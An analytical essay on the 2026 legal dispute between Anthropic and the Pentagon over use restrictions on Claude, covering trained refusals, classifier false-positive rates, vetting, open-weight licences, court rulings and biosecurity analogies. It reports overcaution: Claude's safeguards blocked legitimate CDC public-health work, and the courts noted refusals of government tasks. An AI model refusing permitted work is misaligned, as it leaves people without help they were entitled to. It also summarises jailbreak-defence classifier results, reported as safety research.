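Training is the only technical safeguard that still works when the developer cannot monitor how the model is used. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests by rewarding it for doing so. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, so it remains in place on a classified network with no connection to the developer.

Anthropic uses training to enforce its most serious prohibitions. According to the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said this makes the model follow principles such as respecting "individual privacy and political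 freedom".

In principle, Anthropic could have trained Claude Gov to refuse requests connected with autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. But a model has to recognise such a request from its text, so it would probably also have refused much permitted intelligence work. The Pentagon would probably have noticed, because its tests before deployment compare a new model's answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not supervise these tests, and the Pentagon could decline to install a model that failed them.

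The Pentagon can be slow to grant such approvals, even for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the service in February. The Pentagon added it to its list of approved tools on August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

Trained refusals also worry the customer more than a contract clause does, because an officer can read a contract before an operation but may discover a trained refusal only when the model declines an urgent request. The appeals court's majority noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026,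 *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The district court thought the Pentagon's testing was an adequate answer, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Testing should reliably find frequent refusals but could miss one that happens once in a hundred thousand prompts, so the appeals court's concern has some basis, although it applies to any supplier's model. But if the Pentagon treats trained refusals as a security risk, suppliers lose the only technical safeguard that does not require them to monitor the customer.

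### The refusals at the disease-control agency

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one case of a model refusing official work, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The agency was using commercial Claude, which has both trained refusals and live safeguards. The district court's account does not specify which of the two stopped the prompts.

Such errors are likely in public health work. Staff at an agency that studies outbreaks have to ask how diseases spread, who is vulnerable and why treatments fail, and a model built for the general public has little evidence that the person asking works there.

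Anthropic worked to fix the problem, which an email in the Pentagon negotiations described as "almost resolved". The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer. It does show that a safeguard designed for the public can block a legitimate expert, and that a supplier can usually fix this once it knows who the expert is.

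### Ten violations in a million prompts

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 prompts are prohibited. A classifier catches 99 percent of the prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

- It catches 9.9 of the 10 prohibited prompts on average, so about 10.
- It also flags 0.1 percent of the 999,990 permitted prompts, or about 1,000.
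- It raises about 1,010 alarms in total, of which about 1 percent are real.

If a cleared reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged prompt, a million prompts would create about 168 hours of work. The GenAI.mil portal serves 3 million people, so if a third of them each sent one prompt a day, reviewing the flagged ones would take about 21 people working full-time. Blocking every flagged prompt automatically would save that effort, but the system would refuse about 100 legitimate requests for every prohibited one it stopped, and in a military system some of those legitimate requests might be urgent.

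Alarms are more reliable when a violation involves many prompts. If a surveillance programme accounted for 1,000 of the million, the same classifier would raise 990 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about half would be real. A supplier is therefore more likely to detect a large, continuing programme than a single forbidden request.

Companies have published comparable rates for classifiers that try to stop people from getting help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7 percent of the unsafe biology conversations in a test. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported that classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to defeat Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent, while raising refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.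 A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate of 0.05 percent still means 500 refusals in a million prompts. If only 10 of those prompts were prohibited, almost all the refusals would be mistakes. The companies also ran these tests themselves, measuring detection on hostile prompts but refusals on ordinary traffic. Most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with pathogens, so a laboratory that studies them could expect far more refusals than the average customer.

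Classifiers are also relatively well suited to biology. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are hazardous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can detect the hazard in the answer itself. A list of vehicles and coordinates is harder to classify because it is not hazardous in itself.

### When the prompt does not show the purpose

The calculation above assumed that prohibited prompts differ from permitted ones. Suppose instead that all 10 prohibited prompts are the vehicle request, and that 10,000 permitted prompts in the same million have exactly the same words and similar images. A classifier that reads only the words and images can't tell them apart, so to catch the 10 it would have to flag the other 10,000 as well. This would falsely flag about 1 percent of permitted prompts, ten times the rate in the example, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

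A supplier that runs the model can look beyond a single prompt and may see which office an account belongs to, what other software is connected, and how requests change over time. A program that requests vehicle coordinates every few seconds, day and night, probably has no person reading each answer. But an automated flood map could produce the same pattern, so the supplier would have good reason to ask questions but too little evidence to accuse anyone.

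The two restrictions that Anthropic wanted differ in how easily a provider can detect violations. Mass surveillance usually leaves traces in the prompts, because somebody has to give the model the personal data. Even then, phone records may not show whether their owners are Americans, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's contract make the officer's intent relevant. Lethal autonomous warfare may leave no trace in the prompts, because whether a person approves each target depends on the Pentagon's own procedures and software, several steps after the model has answered.

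Someone would need records from the customer's side to establish that fact. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that would create them. Military software would surround the supplier's model and log every prompt, model version and human intervention. The model's answer could never trigger a weapon directly, because a designated person or institution would have to authorise the action. An inspector with access to the log could check whether someone had approved a strike, and perhaps how long the approval took.

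Wei and Shu did not design it for that inspector, however. They want the state to control the logs, the refusal rules and the timing of any update, and they see a supplier's refusals and its power to withdraw as threats to a state's authority. Their paper is purely conceptual and omits the framework's internal workings, so it does not show that the design would work. It does clearly state the military buyer's position, which is that the supplier provides analysis that the state can replace at any time, and only the state decides what the analysis may be used for.

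As a compromise, the Pentagon could keep the log and let independent inspectors with security clearances check a sample of it against the contract. OpenAI's published contract terms don't provide for this. However, the Pentagon plans to form a working group with AI companies and cloud providers, which OpenAI describes as a forum for discussing new capabilities and privacy. Its members might be able to use it to negotiate inspections.

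### What vetting can and cannot do

When a prompt's purpose is unclear, a provider can check who sent it. Sellers of synthetic DNA similarly screen both the order and the customer. Since 2025, AI companies have started programmes that give vetted users wider access to capabilities restricted for the public.

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a special access programme alongside GPT-5 to give approved life-science organisations a less restricted version for work such as biodefence. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets verified people and companies do security work that its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. A security expert and a criminal may need the same answer about a program's flaws, so identity is useful evidence of which one is asking.

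Anthropic was more restrictive with its Mythos model. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials before making Mythos available outside the company and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it. These programmes address the CDC's problem, because a supplier that knows its customer can remove a safeguard that blocks that customer's proper work and keep it for everyone else.

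Identity checks do much less to restrain a vetted customer than to keep others out. The NSA protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If Mythos finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency could have it repaired or use it to spy. Mythos would describe the flaw the same way in either case, and the provider cannot tell which the agency will do by confirming that the user is the NSA.

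A credential check would not have enforced Anthropic's bans, because it would have approved the people whose conduct Anthropic wanted to limit. Nobody doubted that the customer was the Pentagon, that its officers had security clearances or that targeting was part of their job. Background checks under the US select agent rules have the same weakness against people with authorised access.

Vetting can still help if the supplier applies it to individual offices instead of the whole department. The supplier could give accounts to a military hospital and a logistics command but not to a targeting cell, much as OpenAI says it has excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. If the supplier controls the accounts, this rule is easier to check than a rule about purpose. But it would also deny the targeting cell help with routine work such as scheduling leave, and it would not prevent the logistics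 command from sending its results to someone else.

### Open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the developer cannot check prompts or close accounts. It also cannot rely on the model to keep refusing prohibited requests, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. The only remaining limits are the licence and any attached use policy, which forbid very little for most such models.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of January 2026. It reviewed their model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, and counted only 106 models, or 21.2 percent, with an acceptable use policy. About 61 percent had a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets anyone use,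 change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose.

Even a written policy may not bind the user. Chae and colleagues give several reasons:

- A use policy generally needs the user's agreement, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights without conditions on use, so a separate policy that takes some of them back conflicts with the licence and may lose.
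- These licences rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights at all, because copyright requires a human author. No court has settled the question.
- The developer usually has no practical way to find out how people use the model.

Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up about 19 percent of the sample, show how weak the arrangement can be. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but their licences are permissive, and neither the licences nor the model cards mention the policy. A military engineer could download Qwen and read all the accompanying documents without learning that Alibaba prohibits any uses.

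Meta wrote its restrictions into the Llama licence, which gives it a better legal position. Chae and colleagues recommend that other developers include standard use policies in licences written specifically for open-weight models. This would resolve the conflict with permissive licences and give users clearer notice of the restrictions, but developers still could not monitor how the models are used on computers they cannot access.

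Licences are especially hard to enforce against a state, even when the developer has a sound licence and proof of a breach. Under US law, a copyright owner can generally sue the federal government only for money, not for an order to stop the use. A developer might have no useful court in which to sue a foreign army. Meta could announce that the researchers who built the Chinese military tool ChatBIT had violated its policy, but it could not take back the copy of Llama they had downloaded.

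## Courts, Congress and treaty talks on who sets the limits, 2026

On March 9, 2026, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal trial court in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements. Neither court decided whether a supplier should be able to limit how a military uses its model. Only legislation or a treaty could set limits for every supplier and customer, and by December no law or treaty had done so.

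### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Anthropic received a separate letter under each law, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's analysis for government contractors.

The older law, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global computer industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. It addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it "or otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services and terrorists as such adversaries. The secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces, but has no power under this law over other agencies or over what contractors do outside those systems.

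Section 3252 lets the secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but he must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which measures he considered and why they would not work.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a similar definition, but it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". Those differences largely decided the appeal. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington. No other court can hear that challenge, so Anthropic could not combine its two cases.

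### The California ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California suspended three government measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. The measures were President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about them, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures took full effect.

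Anthropic's main claim was retaliation. It had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without those statements. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons it posed a greater risk than before. She also found no record of a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

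The government answered that Anthropic's refusal would have led to the same result even if the company had kept quiet. It added that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have continued negotiating. Lin thought the record showed Michael politely working towards a deal while Hegseth and Trump separately made a public example of the company.

The evidence of hostility is strong, but Hegseth's February 24 ultimatum supports the government on one point. He threatened the designation if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses", which suggests that signing would have prevented it. Lin inferred the opposite from a government court filing, which said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Because the filing describes a fear the government expressed months later, it is weaker evidence than the ultimatum of what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had signed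 in February.

The finding on sabotage is better supported. Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government's account of the danger also kept changing. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to secretly add something harmful to an update, and that the government had given no concrete reason to think Anthropic would.

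Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting before the company could respond.

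The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Its lawyers had told the court in March that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to Wiley Connect, they also said the section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not entitle the company to a contract or require the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions.

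The ruling also left the other designation in place. A week later, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### The appeals ruling

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit had already shown some sympathy for the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case was pending. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

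At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

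The court divided the same way on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a risk under the 2018 act.

His reasoning depended on two verbs in the act, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so on this reading a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

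Anthropic had argued that it could not access a model after delivery. The majority thought this missed the longer-term problem, because the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. The majority also accepted a complete exclusion, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

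Anthropic also lost its procedural challenge. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, let the company respond, and refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority concluded that earlier notice would have made no difference.

Henderson's dissent focused on the meaning of "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that it should be read in a similar sense. She also relied on the act's legislative history, which in her view showed that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". On her reading, the law covers deliberate subversion through deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

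The statute's text gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But the majority's definitions cover a lot of ordinary business, such as a software company blocking a 501st user on a 500-user licence. Katsas's reading still requires a risk to national security, but the court defers broadly to the Pentagon on that question, so in practice the secretary decides which restrictions qualify.

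The majority's concern also did not match the restrictions in dispute. The two bans on Claude Gov were purely contractual, but the majority relied on what Anthropic could build into a later version and on earlier occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. That approach is legitimate under a law about future risk, but it applies to any developer that trains its own models. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a defence against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

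### The same facts in two courts

The two courts drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence:

| Fact | District court in California | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused to drop its two bans | An open negotiating position, which is not sabotage | The actual reason for the exclusion, and a lawful one |
| Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery | This refutes the main danger in Michael's memo | The Pentagon will still need new versions, which Anthropic trains |
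| Anthropic criticised the Pentagon's position in public | A substantial reason for the government's measures | Its advocacy on AI safety was protected, but did not cause the exclusion |
| Hegseth acted before Anthropic could respond | Unlawful, because nothing showed that he had to hurry | Lawful, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly and heard Anthropic afterwards |
| The Pentagon rejected narrower measures | It had not seriously considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable |

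This is partly because the laws differ. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law's definition is narrower. The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions than the removal of one product from the Pentagon's supply chain.

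The majority and Lin do disagree about motive. The majority asked whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology", and found that it had not. Lin asked whether officials had punished the company for taking its argument with the Pentagon to the public. Officials could have been indifferent to Anthropic's views on regulation and still furious about its press campaign, so the majority's finding does not fully address Lin's evidence. Lin's ruling has a weakness too, because Anthropic criticised the Pentagon and refused its terms in the same statement, and it is hard to know which of the two Hegseth was reacting to. He may not have distinguished between them.

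### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

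The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, and appeals courts grant few rehearing requests. The exclusion stands until the court acts. Lin's ruling still blocks the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and further appeals could take years.

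### What the courts left open

Neither court barred suppliers from putting use restrictions in contracts. Anthropic had included them for two years, and Lin treated the Pentagon's refusal to accept them as an ordinary choice by a customer. But the appeals court's ruling makes such restrictions riskier to propose, because the Pentagon may now treat a proposed ban on some military use as grounds for removing the supplier's products from its own systems and its contractors' work.

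Henderson pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same pressure to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Under OpenAI's agreement, for example, the company's classifiers can block requests that cross its red lines, and under the majority's definitions a blocked request looks like a denied function. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement in February and has not called it a risk, but a later secretary could do so without any change in the law.

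The courts also did not decide whether the restricted uses are lawful. Neither case required a judge to rule on whether the Pentagon may build profiles of Americans from purchased location records or let a model choose a target without human approval. The rulings therefore did not change the meaning of an "all lawful uses" clause, and the Pentagon's lawyers still interpret it first.

### What Congress could change

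A new statute would change what every "all lawful uses" contract permits, without negotiation. If Congress banned profiling Americans from purchased records, those contracts would no longer permit it. The ban would also apply to open-weight models the Pentagon had downloaded, which no supplier's contract can restrict. Congressional committees can also demand classified records, while a supplier usually has to rely on what its customer chooses to reveal.

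So far, Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, its main policy on these weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. These requirements help Congress find out if the Pentagon weakens its policy, but do not prevent it from doing so.

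Congress usually puts stricter rules in the annual defence bill because it passes one every year. The bill for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December, so its provisions on AI and autonomous weapons did not yet bind the Pentagon.

A weapons provision that wrote the directive into law would stop a secretary from weakening it without Congress, but it would also preserve the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". To settle the hardest version of the vehicle request, Congress would have to decide whether a model in a data centre is part of the weapon when it picks the truck that a drone then attacks. Congress would also have to define human approval narrowly enough to exclude approval by an officer who accepts every target in a few seconds.

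Surveillance is probably easier to regulate, because a statute can restrict a specific act such as buying records without a warrant. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not pass it. The House vote shows that legislators can write such a rule, but Anthropic might have waited a long time if it had relied on Congress to replace its contract term.

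### The talks in Geneva

International rules on autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing them after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

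The experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, so the decision is still more than another round of discussion. But two of the countries whose weapons would most need to be covered do not want binding rules. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and a nonbinding text would not by itself make any use unlawful under an American contract.

Like Congress, the treaty's drafters will have to decide whether their text covers a model in a data centre. If it covers only the machine that carries the explosive, a government could comply while using software elsewhere to choose the targets. Because the talks concern weapons, even an ambitious agreement would leave out Anthropic's other restriction, on surveillance of Americans.

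### Who should decide

The government argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Katsas and Rao made the same point more calmly, saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Soldiers also bear the consequences if a model refuses an urgent task, which the majority called a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters.

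The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and courts protect individual rights against both Congress and the president, so winning an election does not give a president sole authority over the military. Elections are also a weak check on secret conduct, because voters cannot punish a government for a surveillance programme they have never heard of. The government can answer that Congress is free to legislate and has mostly chosen not to, and that someone has to make decisions in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of the Pentagon's authority to act within the law, but it does not show that every company must help with whatever the law has failed to prohibit.

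Anthropic bases its position on a supplier's freedom not to sell. If a company declines to provide a model for autonomous warfare, the government can still wage it with another model that it buys or builds.

Critics can reply that this freedom is harder to defend when there is only one suitable supplier, as Anthropic reportedly was for classified work in early 2026. If all the leading developers had adopted the same two bans, a few executives would in effect have set military policy, and the public could not have voted them out. The objection is strong in principle but weaker in this case, because other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon began moving its work off Claude.

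A company's refusal is also an unreliable way to protect the public, because companies can loosen their own rules, as OpenAI and Google both did on military work. If Americans have a right not to be profiled in bulk, its protection should not depend on which company wins the contract.

That is the best argument for leaving the decision to legislatures. They can hear from the military and the developers, set limits in public and change them when the technology improves. But they are slow. Congress had not settled either of Anthropic's two questions by December, and the experts in Geneva have until late 2028 just to produce a text. Legislators might also decide to permit both uses. People who want Congress to decide would have to accept that result as policy, although Anthropic could reasonably decline to take part.

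These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Congress can set the minimum rules, the Pentagon can choose suppliers that will do everything those rules allow, and a company can turn down the work. It is harder to settle what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses. The democratic argument supports replacing Anthropic, but it does not justify Hegseth's attempt to cut off the company's unrelated business, an attempt that even the government's lawyers stopped defending.

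The exclusion under the 2018 act is a closer case. Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, so the Pentagon had a practical reason to go further. But it could have sought the same result by writing a ban on Claude into those contractors' agreements, without declaring an American company's openly stated terms a threat to national security.

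## Where the comparison with biosecurity holds and what it predicts

Researchers have drawn on biosecurity's rules for scientists and its treaties between states to think about AI. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) adapts the seven categories of dual-use research of concern to language models. Helping a pathogen evade detection, for example, becomes making a digital system's behaviour hard to predict or detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control but also cites precedents in biological weapons control for separating permitted uses from prohibited ones.

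The rewritten research categories are too broad to help with a military contract. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that all research on powerful generative AI belongs in the category of concern, partly because the label would make politicians take the technology seriously. Because that category includes every capable model, it can't be used to distinguish using a model to map a flood from using it to draw up a target list.

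In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the focus on biological and similar weapons has drawn attention away from existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and target selection. They object to treating biology as AI's main danger, but biology's rules can still be informative about targeting. They would remove personal data from the material that developers use to train models, and they suggest that armed forces may have to avoid commercial models altogether. Removing personal data from training would not stop an office from pasting purchased phone records into a prompt.

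Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) objects on political grounds, arguing that leading AI companies used the language of non-proliferation to present themselves as the responsible stewards of a dangerous technology. A government could agree that the technology is dangerous and still reject the companies as its stewards, which is roughly what the Pentagon did.

### What the two problems share

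In both fields, an outsider can rarely observe the purpose of the work. Lu and Lewis's *Governance strategies for biological AI* describes MegaSyn, a model its developers used to look for medicines, partly by penalising toxic molecules. When they rewarded toxicity instead, the model proposed more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules. Even suspicious behaviour may not reveal what the work is for. Anthropic banned researchers who had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised their work, but it remained unsure what they were trying to do, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

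*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, compares technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is built into both armed forces and the civilian economy. Biotechnology is difficult to monitor on both measures. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives the example of a fermenter that could make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant full of unrelated trade secrets. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the same measures to general-purpose models and finds ambiguity at every stage, from the training data to the finished system. Converting such a model from civilian to military use is also cheap and quick, so an observer has less to notice.

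Lists also go out of date in both fields. The US list of 15 agents did not cover horsepox, and the Pentagon defined autonomous weapons before anyone had to ask whether a language model in a data centre could be part of one. A rule based on purpose lasts longer. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention already covers pathogens designed with AI, because the treaty depends on what an agent is for, not how it was made. Another option is to test for function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government and industry, who stressed the need to screen biological sequences by what they do. A list of vehicle coordinates has no comparable function to test, since it is equally useful for a rescue or an attack.

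Finally, the people doing the work are usually the first to classify it. Two staff members at Sandia National Laboratories told the National Academies that researchers can overstate the benefits of their work because they are enthusiastic about it, and discount the risks because they lack specific information about threats. They thought the problem might be milder at laboratories like theirs, where staff can see more detail about threats. The Pentagon also has that information, but its officials have a strong reason to approve new uses of AI. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told them that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) concludes from the history of research oversight that complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for AI trained on dangerous pathogen data. The case for outside oversight is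 at least as strong for military uses of AI.

### Where they differ

The largest difference is in funding. In US research policy, the government pays the scientists who must follow its rules, whereas in military AI it pays the supplier that wants to restrict how it uses the supplier's models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the research rules depend on public funding, which most AI developers do not need. Military funding discourages a supplier from insisting on restrictions, because it loses revenue if it does.

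Timing also differs. A scientist has to plan an experiment, apply for money and wait, so a reviewer has months to consider it. An officer can write a prompt in seconds and send a slightly different one if the model refuses, so reviewing each prompt beforehand is impractical. The difference is smaller for a whole deployment, such as connecting a model to a drone, because someone has to plan the connection, buy the software and test it.

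Inspection is harder for AI than for biology, though it has not been simple in biology either. Inspectors can visit a laboratory, count its fermenters and compare its purchases with its stated work. Model weights can be copied onto ordinary storage, and a copy used for flood relief is identical to one used for targeting. Large models need data centres, which outsiders can find, but Daley's proposals for monitoring these centres concern how much computing a country uses to train a model. They would not reveal what an officer later asks the model to do.

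Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No measurement of a model's weights could similarly show whether a person approves each target, because that depends on the surrounding software and procedures.

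The two fields also differ in law. A treaty bans biological weapons in all circumstances. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a supplier that forbids them is asking its customer to give up something the law may allow. Governments are still negotiating what the term means, and *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) compares Anthropic's restriction with the description of fully autonomous weapons in a draft text from the UN talks.

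### Why state biodefence is the closer match

Most of these differences come from comparing military AI with university research. The closer comparison is with a government's own biodefence programme.

| | University research | State biodefence | Military use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The government that funds the work | States, through a treaty | A supplier, through a contract |
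| Who has to follow it | Scientists and their institutions | The state | The state, as customer |
| Who first judges whether the work is allowed | The scientist | The state | The state |
| What outsiders can examine | Grant proposals and published papers | Annual declarations that nobody checks | Whatever the contract and the deployment let the supplier see |
| Main worry | Someone else will misuse the result | The state will use its own work for a forbidden end | The state will use the model for a forbidden end |

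A university scientist normally wants to publish, and research rules are based on predictions of what strangers could do with the paper. A biodefence laboratory works partly in secret, for a government that has its own lawyers and soldiers. A military office that uses Claude or ChatGPT on a classified network is in much the same position as the biodefence laboratory.

The American biodefence projects that journalists revealed in 2001 suggest how a restriction on military AI is most likely to fail. Officials had no plan to attack anyone with germs, but they interpreted "protective" broadly, left the work out of their annual declarations, and had no outside body to correct them. A similar failure with AI would probably begin with a legal opinion, perhaps that sorting a purchased database is not "deliberate tracking", or that an officer who approves a target every few seconds is exercising judgment.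 The Soviet programme shows that a state can also break a rule outright, but the American cases are better evidence about the Pentagon, which has to deal with Congress, domestic courts and a free press.

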